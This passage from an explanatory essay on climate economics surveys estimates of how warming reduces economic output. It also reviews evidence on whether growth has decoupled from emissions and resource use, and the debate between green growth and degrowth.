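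All of these paths also require intensity to approach zero. To get lasting growth, Brock and Taylor had to drop their assumption that each industry's emissions have a floor. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that clean inputs don't pollute at all. If clean inputs emitted 2% as much per unit of output as today's average, for example from mining the metals for batteries, 2% annual growth would return emissions to today's level in just under 200 years. That leaves a long time to clean up mining, but the intensity of clean inputs would have to keep falling.

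Governments also have to act in time. The best paths in these models are those a perfectly informed planner would choose, and the models don't explain why real governments would choose them. If fossil fuels become expensive to extract, researchers may switch to clean technology without government intervention, but Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that coal will run short soon enough.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2009) found that regulation in rich countries alone may avert a global disaster if σ is high enough and clean technology spreads to poorer countries. *Endogenous green technology innovation and diffusion with strategic international spillovers* also adds spillovers between countries to this kind of model.

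Most of these models count pollution only as something people dislike and leave out its harm to production. That makes abatement look more costly than it is, because cleaner air and a stable climate can also raise output. When Acemoglu and colleagues let a worse environment reduce productivity in their model, an economy without environmental policy ended in either environmental disaster or consumption shrinking towards zero.

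## How much income does climate damage take from growth?

Abating pollution and overfilling a pollution sink both cost money. Economists have tried since the early 1990s to estimate the cost of overfilling the sinks for carbon dioxide, and their figures for the end of this century range from about 2% of world output to more than half of it.

### From emissions to lost output

Many of them build on DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus developed around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, DICE-2023, which joins an ordinary growth model to a small model of the climate. Production causes emissions, at an intensity that at first falls by 1.5% a year. Emissions add to the carbon in the air and warm the planet, and warming takes a percentage of output. If T is the warming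 in °C since 1765, the share lost is

D = 0.003467 × T².

Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that 3°C of warming causes a loss of 3.1% of income. They take 1.6 percentage points of this from a review of published studies and add 1 point for tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. They add another half point by judgement, because the studies generally omit extreme weather, the loss of species, ocean acidification and social unrest.

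If governments keep to current policies, the DICE model projects warming of 3.6°C and a loss of 4.4% of output in 2100. If the economy grows at 2% a year, that loss delays the income people could have had in 2100 by a little over two years. Cutting emissions to zero in 2100 would cost 2.7% of output, which is less than the loss from damage, so the damage is worth avoiding even though it barely slows growth.

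DICE's assumptions make this result almost inevitable. Technical progress follows a preset path, about 1.7% a year now and a little under 1% by 2100, regardless of warming. Damage can slow growth only by leaving less output to invest. In World3, by contrast, pollution can deprive industry of capital until output collapses.

DICE also leaves out how fast the planet warms. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet on the costs of climate change, separates costs that last as long as the heat, such as extra cooling, from one-time costs, such as moving a business away from a rising sea. Fast warming costs more because firms have to scrap buildings and machines before they wear out.

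### A lower level or slower growth

Warming might cut output by a fixed percentage, as a permanent increase in cooling bills would. It might instead slow growth, for example if heat made research or the adoption of new technology less productive. The table shows an economy whose output starts at 1 and would grow by 2% a year without warming.

| Years from now | No damage | One-off loss of 5% | Growth lower by half a point |
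|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 7.24 | 6.88 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 52.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

After a century, the one-off loss leaves income 5% lower, while slower growth leaves it 39% lower. After ten years the two look the same, so they are hard to tell apart in a short record. Bilal and Stock (2025) explain in *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change* that a few decades of data cannot reveal effects over a century without an assumption about how the effects persist.

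That assumption can matter more than the data. Bilal and Stock report that Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz put the same temperature estimates into a climate-economy model under each assumption. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide did $33 of damage if heat lowered the level of output, and $220 if it lowered growth.

### Hot years in single countries

Most empirical studies compare a country's growth in unusually hot years with its growth in ordinary ones. In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel did this for 166 countries over 1960–2010. They found that productivity peaks at an average temperature of about 13°C, so warming helps cold countries and harms hot ones. They assumed that each country's growth changes for as long as the warming lasts. On that basis, unrestrained warming would make world GDP per person 23% lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be. Barker points out in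 *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, a critical comment on the study, that this loss is about nine times an estimate Nordhaus published in 2018.

Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, argue that a country's growth cannot stay slower than other countries' for ever, because countries copy each other's technology. In their model, a country's technology next year depends partly on its own technology this year and partly, with weight ω, on the world's best. Suppose heat makes a country worse at adopting and inventing things, which sets its technology back half a per cent a year. If ω is zero, the country falls further behind for ever. If ω is 5%, it also closes 5% of the gap every year, so the gap stops widening at about 10%, because 5% of 10% offsets the half a per cent lost each year.

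In support, they show that technologically leading countries grow at similar rates regardless of how many patents each takes out, and that gaps in income between countries persist while gaps in growth rates fade. They then estimate the effect of temperature shocks on GDP over 1960–2019. In a country averaging 25°C, a year that is unexpectedly 1°C hotter than normal cuts GDP by about 1%, and GDP stays lower for years. They project that 3.7°C of warming would reduce world GDP by 8–13% by 2099.

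The difference is largest in hot places. For sub-Saharan Africa they project a 21% loss of income, compared with 5% if the effects lasted only as long as each hot year and 88% if the effects on growth were permanent. If African incomes would otherwise grow by 2% a year, an 88% loss would leave people in 2100 with about half of today's income.

Their argument rules out countries diverging for ever, because countries can copy one another's technology, but it doesn't rule out slower growth worldwide. If warming slowed research in the leading countries, growth would slow everywhere. Nath and colleagues allow for this, which adds almost one percentage point to the loss by 2099, but they say they have no direct evidence on how heat affects innovation.

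### Hot years for the whole planet

Studies of how each country's temperature affects its output usually remove any effects that all countries share in a given year, so that a worldwide recession doesn't distort the result. This also removes the effect of a year that is hot everywhere. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, therefore measured how world output responds to global temperature. They used data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, and on 43 countries going back to 1860.

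In the larger group of countries, a global temperature shock scaled to 1°C lowered world GDP per person by as much as 14% after six years. A permanent rise of 1°C would lower it by 22–34%. The same method applied to each country's own temperature gave a loss of only about 3%. The study attributes half of the larger effect to extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which follow global temperature, especially ocean temperature, more closely than local temperature.

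Bilal and Känzig estimate in the January 2026 revision of their paper that warming of 3°C by 2100 would lower GDP per person in that year by 53% (95% confidence interval 29–77%). They assume that warming lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, so the estimate doesn't come from compounding a permanent slowdown in growth.

The loss is measured against a future without further warming. Harvard Magazine's *What is the Economic Impact of Climate Change on Global GDP?* (2024) reports Bilal's example of American GDP, which is roughly $25 trillion and might grow to $112 trillion by 2100 without climate change. Half of that would be $56 trillion, still more than twice today's GDP.

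Their method has its own weaknesses, because there is only one global temperature series and its natural swings are usually a tenth or two of a degree. The result therefore depends on scaling up small changes. Still, the effect appears in different periods and remains when they leave out El Niño years and volcanic eruptions. If they are right, world GDP per person would now be over 20% higher had the planet not warmed since 1960. They think nobody noticed the loss because it built up gradually.

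*Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming* (Neal, Newell and Pitman, 2025) reached a similar view with a different method. It added worldwide weather to three leading models of single countries, because bad weather that hurts a country's suppliers also hurts that country. For warming of more than 3°C by 2100, the average loss of income rose from 11% to 40%, according to Neal.

### A retraction and the newest estimates

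Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published the most widely reported recent estimate in *Nature* in 2024. Using data from more than 1,600 regions, they projected that climate change would lower world income by 19% by 2050. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 after two published critiques, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The estimate should therefore not be treated as established.

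Faulty data for Uzbekistan in 1995–1999 had strongly influenced the estimates, and the authors had understated the statistical uncertainty. One of the critiques, by Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, found that leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%. The authors' own corrected analysis lowers the projected loss in 2050 only from 19% to 17%, The Independent reported. When the authors retracted the paper, they said they would submit a new version for peer review. If incomes would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, a 17% loss would still leave them 36% higher after 25 years.

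Newer work mostly refines the method. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026), Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner used data from 1,659 regions to show that assuming warming is even across the seasons understates the harm, because northern summers are warming faster than the yearly average. Correcting for this lowers estimated mid-century growth by a further 0.05 percentage points a year, about 16% of the damage in the usual calculation, and brings the total loss to nearly 0.4 points a year.

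*Persistent Temperature, Capital Structure, and the Long-Run Level of Output* (Nguyen, 2026) finds that persistent warming reduces long-run output per person more in economies with more capital and longer-lasting capital. Rich countries may therefore be less safe than studies of short hot spells suggest. *Rising Temperatures, Melting Incomes* (Mohaddes and Raissi) estimates a global loss of up to 24% by 2100 under high emissions.

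The next table applies the main end-of-century estimates to incomes that would otherwise grow by 2% a year for 75 years, to 4.4 times today's.

| Estimate | Warming | Income lost | Income compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023, current policies | 3.6°C | 4.4% | 4.2 times |
| Nath and colleagues | 3.7°C | 8–13% | 3.8–4.1 times |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | High emissions | 23% | 3.4 times |
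| Mohaddes and Raissi | High emissions | Up to 24% | 3.4 times or more |
| Neal and colleagues | Above 3°C | 40% | 2.6 times |
| Bilal and Känzig | 3°C | 53% (29–77%) | 2.1 times (1.0–3.1) |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap between estimates comes from how long economists let the effects last and whether they use local or global temperature. More data of the same kind may not settle either question. In *A Guide to Climate Damages*, Lemoine, Hausman and Shrader (2025) argue that a method can do at most two of three things: rely on something close to a natural experiment, measure the effects of lasting, worldwide and expected warming, and avoid depending on a particular model of the economy. A surprise heatwave in one country is a good natural experiment, but it shows little about how people would respond to a century of expected heat, which might lead them to buy air conditioners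 or change their crops.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, are more pessimistic about estimating the damage. The effect of temperature varies between places and changes as people get richer, so economists have to assume some of that variation away. A few economic disasters and miracles can then drive the result, as Uzbekistan's figures did. Curtin and Burgess advise caution in using any of these estimates, though they accept that carbon emissions do harm.

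Economists who pool existing studies also disagree. Howard (2026) compares a survey by Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat with one that he wrote with Thomas Sterner. A middle figure from the Howard and Sterner survey is a loss of 9% of output at 3°C of warming, three times the DICE figure. Still, estimates have risen over time, and the damage coefficient in DICE has almost doubled since the 2016 version.

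### When the average may mislead

All of these estimates rely on data from a world that has warmed by less than 1.5°C. In the working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put a "warning label" on their damage function for large temperature increases. They fitted it to estimates for 1–4°C of warming, and it contains no threshold.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2012 how much the choice of damage function matters beyond that range. His alternative nearly matches the DICE function at 3°C but rises far more steeply at higher temperatures.

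| Warming | Output lost in DICE-2023 | Output lost in Weitzman's function |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4.5°C | 7% | 15% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 50% |
| 12°C | 50% | 99% |

Data from today's climate can't show which column is closer to the truth. But the last row of the DICE column is hard to believe. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that with 11–12°C of warming, most people would live in places that sometimes became too hot and humid for the human body to cool itself.

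Weitzman's best-known argument, from 2009, is about unlikely but extreme losses of income. Suppose a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's income, and the chance of income falling that low is 1%. Suppose each further tenfold fall in income makes a dollar worth another 100 times as much and is a hundredth as likely. The first disaster then adds 1% × 100 = 1 to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, the second adds 0.01% × 10,000 = 1, and each worse one adds 1 again. The sum grows without limit, so people should apparently give up almost everything now to guard against disaster.

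Weitzman did not recommend this. He argued that extreme outcomes can dominate the answer, and that people who must infer the odds from limited experience cannot safely assume they shrink fast. If the chance fell a thousandfold at each step instead of a hundredfold, the sum would be finite.

Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special assumptions about probabilities and preferences. When he ran DICE with extreme settings, catastrophe required a combination of temperatures highly sensitive to carbon dioxide, steeply rising damage and a failure to respond. People could learn that things were going badly and cut emissions. That is a fair answer if the warning comes early, but ending emissions after a late warning would only roughly halt the temperature rise, and the warming would last for centuries. Climate scientists have since narrowed the uncertainty about warming, though the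 uncertainty about damage remains much wider. Weitzman estimated a chance of about 5% that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause more than 7°C of warming, while the IPCC judged in 2021 that a doubling would very likely cause between 2 and 5°C.

Tipping points could produce such outcomes. DICE adds 1% for them, a figure from a 2021 study by Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner. They combined existing models of eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost and melting ice sheets. Together, the tipping points raised the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide by about 25%, with a one-in-ten chance of more than doubling it. Dietz and colleagues thought most of their figures were probably too low. They found that a weaker Atlantic current slightly reduces world damage, because they counted the cooling of Europe but not the changes in rainfall.

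Researchers linked to the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker renewed the criticism in February 2026. They objected that the models smooth out damage, rely on average temperatures, and ignore shocks and cascading failures, such as a drought that leads to a food crisis and then war (CleanTechnica, *How Climate Economics Got the Risks Wrong*, 2026). The lead author told Common Dreams (2026) that the models "assume the future will behave like the past".

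Barrage and Nordhaus answer that a model can be useful without copying the world, and that a simple one shows clearly how much consumption people should give up now to consume more later. They also note that temperatures in their scenarios stay within the fitted range for the first hundred years. Bilal and Stock point out that most questions about whole economies involve just as many uncertain numbers. Bilal and Känzig think the models' basic structure is sound, and that the models gave small cost estimates because economists had fitted them to local temperatures.

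These replies defend using the models to guide how much to spend on abatement, but Bilal and Stock concede that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to quantify the deep uncertainty about a climate outside human experience.

### Does climate damage put a bound on growth?

In most of the estimates, people end up poorer than they would have been without climate damage but richer than they are now. Bilal, whose damage estimates are among the highest, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that growth would continue.

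That conclusion depends on how fast economists assume incomes would grow without climate damage. Spread over the years to 2100, Bilal and Känzig's estimated 53% loss takes about one percentage point a year off growth. Incomes that would have grown by 2% a year would still grow by about 1%, but incomes that would have grown by 1% would barely grow at all. At the top of their confidence interval, the loss is nearly two points a year, which would cancel almost all growth for the rest of the century even if incomes would otherwise have grown by 2% a year.

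If warming affects only the level of output, such a stagnation ends when warming does. Once net carbon dioxide emissions reach about zero, damage stops rising, and output grows at its old rate from a lower level. If warming lowers the growth rate, the slowdown lasts as long as temperatures stay high, but it ends growth only if it is as large as the underlying rate of progress. With the half-point slowdown in the first table, output still more than quadruples in a century.

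Climate damage could therefore permanently cap output if emissions never stopped, if heat did enough lasting harm to innovation, or if the climate crossed a threshold beyond which societies could no longer keep their farms, cities and governments working. The models barely represent the third case, so their projections of continued growth are weak evidence against it.

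## Has growth separated from pollution so far?

Climate damage stops rising only when net emissions reach about zero, so it matters how quickly emissions fall while economies grow. Economists have gathered evidence on growth and pollution since the early 1990s, first for smog and dirty water and later for carbon dioxide.

### The environmental Kuznets curve

In 1991 the Princeton economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared air pollution in cities around the world to study how a North American trade agreement might affect the environment. Sulphur dioxide and smoke levels rose as poor countries grew and fell as richer ones did. Both peaked at an income of about $4,000–5,000 per person in 1985 dollars. Economists called this pattern the *environmental Kuznets curve*, because Simon Kuznets had suggested in 1955 that inequality also rises and then falls as a country develops.

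A World Bank study by Nemat Shafik and Sushenjit Bandyopadhyay soon found that sulphur dioxide and soot follow the hump, but some other kinds of pollution don't. Access to clean water and sanitation improved steadily with income, while household rubbish and carbon dioxide per person kept rising. Pollution seems to fall earliest when it harms people who live near it and can press their own government to act. Carbon dioxide harms people everywhere, including people not yet born, so a country that cuts its emissions gets only a small part of the benefit.

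The usual test fits a curve to emissions per person, p, and income per person, y:

ln p = c + b₁ ln y − b₂(ln y)².

If b₁ and b₂ are both positive, emissions peak at y = exp(b₁/(2b₂)). With b₁ = 4, the peak is at about $8,900 if b₂ = 0.22 and about $22,000 if b₂ = 0.20, so a small error in b₂ moves the peak a long way. When Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas Selden fitted carbon dioxide data in 1995, one form of the curve put the peak at about $35,000 a person and another put it above $8 million. In 2001, David Stern and Michael Common estimated that sulphur emissions peak at about $9,000 using data from rich countries only, but at over $100,000 using data from the whole world.

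Income and emissions also both trend over time, and two trending series can look related even when neither affects the other. In 2002 William Harbaugh, Arik Levinson and David Wilson repeated the early work on city air with corrected and longer data. They found that the shape of the curve changed with the choice of years, cities and controls, and concluded that the evidence for a hump was weak.

Even if pollution does rise and then fall as countries get richer, that would not show that higher income causes the fall. The Green Solow model produces the same pattern without any change in policy, while China's record suggests that policy can cause the fall. After the government required power stations to install scrubbers, China's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 75% between 2007 and 2016, according to satellite measurements, while India's rose by half. China was much poorer at that point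 than the United States had been when American emissions peaked.

Critics also suspected that rich countries had cut pollution by moving their dirty industries abroad, which today's poor countries could not do because they would have nowhere to move them. Relocation explains little of the fall in ordinary air pollution. Levinson calculated in 2009 that pollution from American factories had fallen by about 60% in 30 years, mostly because of cleaner technology, while their output rose by 70%. Trade matters more for carbon dioxide. Glen Peters and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the emissions embodied in rich countries' net imports from poorer ones had grown from 0.4 billion tonnes in 1990 to 1.6 billion in 2008.

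### Emissions and output in 2025 and 2026

World output grew by about 3.1% in 2025 and carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry by about 0.4%, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise in emissions at 0.7%, and other estimates go up to 1.2%. The table uses the IEA's figure for 2025, and the Global Carbon Project's projections and the IMF's growth forecast for 2026.

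| | Change in emissions | Change in output | Change in emissions per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and industry, 2025 | +0.4% | +3.1% | −2.6% |
| Fossil fuels and cement, 2026 | −0.4% | +3.1% | −3.4% |
| The same plus land use, 2026 | +1.2% | +3.1% | −1.9% |
| Needed each year for an even chance of 2°C | −4% | +3% | −7% |

So emissions per dollar are falling a quarter to half as fast as even the 2°C budget requires. Argus' *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) reports that total greenhouse gas emissions rose 0.9% in 2025 to a record 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

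The projected fall in fossil emissions in 2026 may not last. According to Carbon Brief, it comes largely from a 1.9% drop in oil emissions after the Iran conflict closed the strait of Hormuz, and coal emissions are still rising slightly. The projection for total fossil emissions ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Peters told the Global Carbon Project that a one-year drop is not a peak "unless it is driven by structural change".

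Emissions per dollar can fall because people use less energy per dollar or because the energy gets cleaner. World energy use grew by 1.3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. That was slower than GDP growth, so energy per dollar fell by nearly 2%, while emissions per unit of energy fell by only about 0.9%. Most of the year's fall in emissions per dollar came from efficiency, but only cleaner energy can bring emissions to zero. Energy per dollar fell by about 1.3% a year between 2019 and 2024, more slowly than in the 2010s, mainly because progress in China slowed.

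### Which countries have cut emissions while growing?

Forty economies significantly cut their fossil carbon dioxide emissions over 2016–2025 while growing, up from 22 in the previous decade, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from CSIRO, the Australian science agency. These economies produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. The Global Carbon Project, which supplies the data, normally counts emissions in the country where they occur.

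A *consumption-based* count instead assigns emissions to the country that buys the finished goods, adding the emissions from making imports and subtracting those from making exports. Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* reports that ECIU's study uses consumption-based data. The study found 43 countries in absolute decoupling over 2015–2023, up from 32 in the decade before the Paris Agreement. These countries produce 36.1% of emissions, and more than 20 have sustained decoupling for two decades. Imports therefore do not account for the recent cuts in most of these countries. But ECIU's test is easier to pass because it compares emissions and output at the start and end of a period and does not require the fall in emissions to be statistically significant.

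Individual countries can still look very different depending on whether imports are counted. In *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, Timothée Parrique, an economist who favours degrowth, looks at Romania, whose emissions halved when its communist economy collapsed in the 1990s. He points out that the average Romanian's footprint, counting imports, rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999 to 4.1 tonnes in 2023. Average income more than doubled over the same years, though, so Romania did achieve relative decoupling.

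China and India, which matter most for the global total, are also decoupling only in relative terms, with emissions growing more slowly than GDP. Fossil emissions in the rich countries of the OECD peaked around 2005 and fell by about 1.5% a year over 2015–2024, according to an earlier edition of the Global Carbon Project's count. In the rest of the world they rose by just over 2% a year, down from nearly 4.6% a year in the previous decade. In the newest projections for 2026, emissions fall by 0.9% in China, 1.3% in the United States and 1.5% in the European Union, and rise by 4.4% in India.

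Weather changes emissions about as much as a year's progress in cutting them does, so data from a single year can be misleading. Emissions in advanced economies rose by 0.5% in 2025, but the IEA estimates that they would have fallen by 0.5% without the cold winter and other weather effects.

### Fast enough for what?

The largest review of the evidence, *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020), covers 835 studies selected from more than 11,000 references. In these studies, material use and greenhouse gas emissions often grew more slowly than GDP (relative decoupling) but rarely fell over the long term while GDP grew (absolute decoupling). Some industrial countries had recently achieved absolute decoupling for carbon dioxide, though it was weaker when studies counted the emissions from producing imports.

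They also looked at *useful exergy*, the work and heat that energy delivers, such as the motion of a car or the heat in a furnace. It showed little sign of decoupling from GDP. Countries had reduced the fuel they needed per dollar mostly by wasting less energy between fuel and use. If this pattern continues, efficiency can cut fuel use per dollar only so far, because waste can't fall below zero. Emissions could still fall, though, if the energy came from the sun or wind.

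Haberl and colleagues concluded that past rates of decoupling could not deliver large, rapid cuts. Their search for studies ended in June 2019. At that time, by the Global Carbon Project's count, at most 22 countries had achieved absolute decoupling over a decade, and it has become less rare since.

Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, asked whether countries that had grown while cutting emissions were cutting them fast enough. They found 11 such countries among 36 rich ones, counting emissions from imports and requiring output to grow in every year from 2013 to 2019. They then divided the 1.5°C carbon budget among countries in proportion to population.

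The 11 countries had cut emissions by an average of 1.6% a year, but to stay within their share of the carbon budget they would have needed cuts of 30% a year by 2025. At their old pace they would take 223 years on average to cut emissions by 95%, and would emit 27 times their share. Britain came closest, but it had cut emissions by 3.1% a year and needed 16%. More recently, OECD emissions have fallen at about the same pace as the 11 countries' average.

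Vogel and Hickel conclude that rich countries need to stop pursuing growth, but their argument for this is weaker than their data. If emissions must fall by 30% a year, emissions per dollar of output must fall by 31% a year with 2% growth, by 30% with no growth, and by 26% if output shrinks by 5% a year. No country has come near any of these rates, so giving up growth would hardly make the target easier to reach. Growth makes much more difference to targets that allow slower cuts, such as an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C.

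The result also depends on dividing the remaining budget equally per person, which favours poor countries. Vogel and Hickel regard an equal split as the minimum that fairness requires, because it ignores past emissions. A government that rejects the equal split would get a looser target, but other countries would have to cut faster to stay within the same global budget.

### Materials and land

Among the big global environmental pressures, carbon dioxide is the best case for decoupling from growth, partly because clean substitutes exist. Materials have decoupled less. The United Nations' International Resource Panel estimates that the world extracted about 31 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and 107 billion in 2024. Extraction grew more slowly than world output, which rose about fivefold over that period, but since about 2000 it has grown nearly as fast.

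A country's *material footprint* counts all the raw materials extracted anywhere in the world to supply what it buys. In 2015, Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues calculated it for 186 countries and found that it rises by about 6% when GDP rises by 10%. Many rich countries that seemed to be using fewer materials had been importing goods made from materials extracted elsewhere.

*Evaluating decoupling Evidence Examining Timeframes* (2026) tracks the material footprint of over 100 countries for 50 years, and Britain's for more than 150. Recent data looked encouraging for 25 countries, according to a summary that Bergensia reposted, but the longer record was much less reassuring. The choice of period matters a lot for this measure because nearly half of all materials are sand, gravel and other building minerals, and construction collapses in a recession. A comparison that starts in a building boom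 and ends after a crash will show a falling footprint, even if the economy has since grown past its old peak and construction is about to recover.

The weight of materials used is also a poor guide to environmental harm. A tonne of gravel in a road does far less damage than a tonne of coal in a furnace, and using more gravel need not fill any pollution sink. Replacing fossil fuels would remove much of the total weight, because people extract about 15 billion tonnes of coal, oil and gas a year and burn nearly all of it. Solar panels and batteries also require mining, but the metals in them stay in use for years and can be recycled.

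The evidence on land is mixed. Crop output has risen by about half since 2000, while total farmland has shrunk slightly because pasture has declined. But cropland has kept expanding. Peter Potapov and colleagues found from satellite images that it grew by 9% between 2003 and 2019, and that about half of the new fields replaced forest or other natural vegetation. Carbon Brief reports that land-use emissions averaged 4.9 billion tonnes a year over 2016–2025, about 21% less than in the previous decade, though they are likely to rise in 2026.

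### Rebound and shifted burdens

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had not reduced coal use, because they made steam power cheaper and people used more of it. The *rebound effect* is the share of an expected saving that is lost to this extra use.

Suppose someone who drives 10,000 kilometres a year replaces a car that burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres with one that burns 6. The new car should save 200 litres a year. But driving now costs less, and if the driver travels 10% farther, the saving is only 140 litres, a rebound of 30%. The driver may also spend the money saved on a flight, which adds an indirect rebound. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and concluded that economy-wide rebound may erase more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency.

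Rebound is a good reason to distrust forecasts that add up the savings engineers promise. The decoupling that countries have already achieved doesn't need to be adjusted for it, because the measured figures compare actual emissions with actual output and so already include rebound. Governments can also use a legal cap on emissions to prevent rebound from raising them in the sectors the cap covers.

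New clean energy may add to fossil fuels instead of replacing them. Richard York found in 2012 that, over the previous half century, each extra unit of electricity from other sources had displaced less than a tenth of a unit from fossil fuels. That pattern has started to change. According to the IEA, renewable and nuclear generation grew by more than world electricity demand in 2025, and coal generation fell.

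A country can also relieve one sink by adding pollution to another. European governments taxed diesel lightly, partly because diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than petrol cars, and nitrogen oxides built up in city air. American distillers turn more than a third of the maize crop into fuel, which replaces some petrol, but growing the maize takes land and sends fertiliser down the Mississippi. Removing sulphur from smoke saves lives but removes particles that reflect sunlight, so the planet warms a little faster. Electric cars reduce oil use, but part of the cut in emissions is lost where power stations burn more coal and gas to charge them. The IEA still estimates that electric cars sold since 2019 reduced net carbon dioxide emissions by about 100 million tonnes in 2025.

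An economy can therefore look clean on whichever measure its government tracks. The planetary boundaries are more useful than carbon figures alone, and on that evidence the overall pressure on sinks is still growing.

### Why past rates may not limit future ones

Advocates of green growth accept much of this record but think it comes from a period when clean energy cost more than dirty energy. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition that promotes clean energy, reports in *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) that the price of solar panels has fallen by 20% a year since 2010. At that pace, a panel that cost $100 in 2010 would cost about $3.50 in 2025.

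Solar power grew by a record 600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to nearly 2,700, more than double its 2022 output and over 8% of the world's electricity. Electric car sales rose over 20% to more than 20 million, and companies added about 110 gigawatts of battery storage, according to GreenTech Lead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025*. ETC reports that renewables supplied 99% of the growth in electricity. Batteries make solar power more useful by storing some of it for use after sunset.

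*Has the clean energy transition stalled*, from the London School of Economics, makes the optimistic case that fossil fuel use will probably peak within a year or two. China and India, the two largest burners of coal, both generated less power from fossil fuels in 2025. India's fall is weaker evidence of a coming peak than China's, because much of it was due to a strong early monsoon that reduced the need for air conditioning and filled hydropower reservoirs.

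Some countries have cut emissions quickly before. France built nuclear power stations so quickly that its carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 30% between 1979 and 1988, while its economy grew by about a fifth. Its emissions per dollar of output fell by roughly 6% a year, close to the rate the world needs to limit warming to 2°C. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. But each case mostly involved one sector of one country, and France's cuts slowed once the reactors were running.

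CSIRO reports that solar, wind and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide in 2026 than in 2025, which offsets about two-thirds of the extra emissions from rising energy demand. Rising demand alone would therefore add about 0.75 billion tonnes, and the yearly gain from these technologies would have to grow by half to cancel that. Cutting total emissions by 4.1% a year would take another 1.8 billion tonnes, so the yearly gain would have to be about five times as large if no other measures contributed. If the gain grew by 20% a year, it would take about nine years to reach that size, during which the remaining carbon budget would shrink and the required rate of cuts would rise.

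Electricity is also the easier part of cutting emissions. ETC estimates that clean electrification could eliminate about 60% of emissions at little or no extra cost. A lecture published by LSE attributes about 20% of emissions to long-distance transport and heavy industry, where cuts cost more, and another 20% to farming and food. It calls farming and food "by far the most difficult sector" because plants capture very little of the sunlight that reaches them and animals waste most of what they eat.

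The optimists are right that the historical average rate of decoupling doesn't limit the future rate, especially when the price of solar panels, the main substitute for fossil fuels, has fallen by more than 95%. But cheaper solar panels don't directly reduce pollution from cattle, cement or cleared forest, and a forecast of rapid decoupling for the whole economy depends on progress in those areas, which has hardly begun.

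### Who expects growth to be green?

The OECD, the World Bank and the United Nations Environment Programme have all promoted *green growth*, the view that output can keep growing while environmental harm falls far enough. Advocates of *degrowth* want rich countries to deliberately reduce their production and consumption, and most see this as part of a wider post-growth economy. A third position, which the economist Jeroen van den Bergh calls *a-growth*, is that governments should set strict environmental limits and ignore what happens to GDP.

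Researchers are more sceptical of green growth than the institutions are. Lewis King, Ivan Savin and Stefan Drews surveyed 789 people who had published on climate policy, and reported in 2023 that 73% held views closer to a-growth or degrowth than to green growth, with a-growth the most popular. Support for green growth was stronger among researchers outside the rich countries. In a survey of the Spanish public that Drews and van den Bergh published in 2016, most respondents thought growth and sustainability were compatible, and about a third preferred to ignore growth or stop it.

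The 73% figure doesn't show that most researchers consider decoupling impossible, because someone who thinks governments should ignore GDP may well expect it to keep rising under strict limits. In 2024, Savin and van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth and classed almost 90% of them as opinion rather than analysis.

Critics of green growth have nevertheless gained ground in official reviews. Parrique (2022), in *Decoupling in the IPCC AR6 WGIII*, pointed out that the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions opened its discussion of decoupling with studies by sceptics, which he took as a sign that the burden of proof had shifted to supporters of green growth. One of those studies, by James Ward and colleagues, argues that GDP can't grow indefinitely without growth in energy and material use, because efficiency eventually reaches a physical limit. Twenty or thirty years of data can't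 show whether emissions and resource use per dollar have a floor.

*Abundance* (2025), by the American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, reopened the political argument. It blames excessive regulation for shortages of housing and clean energy and dismisses degrowth in about two pages. In *Rejecting the rejection of degrowth* (Resilience, 2026), Mike Packard objects most to that dismissal. He also disputes the book's core idea that the limits to growth are artificial, and thinks people could live better with less.

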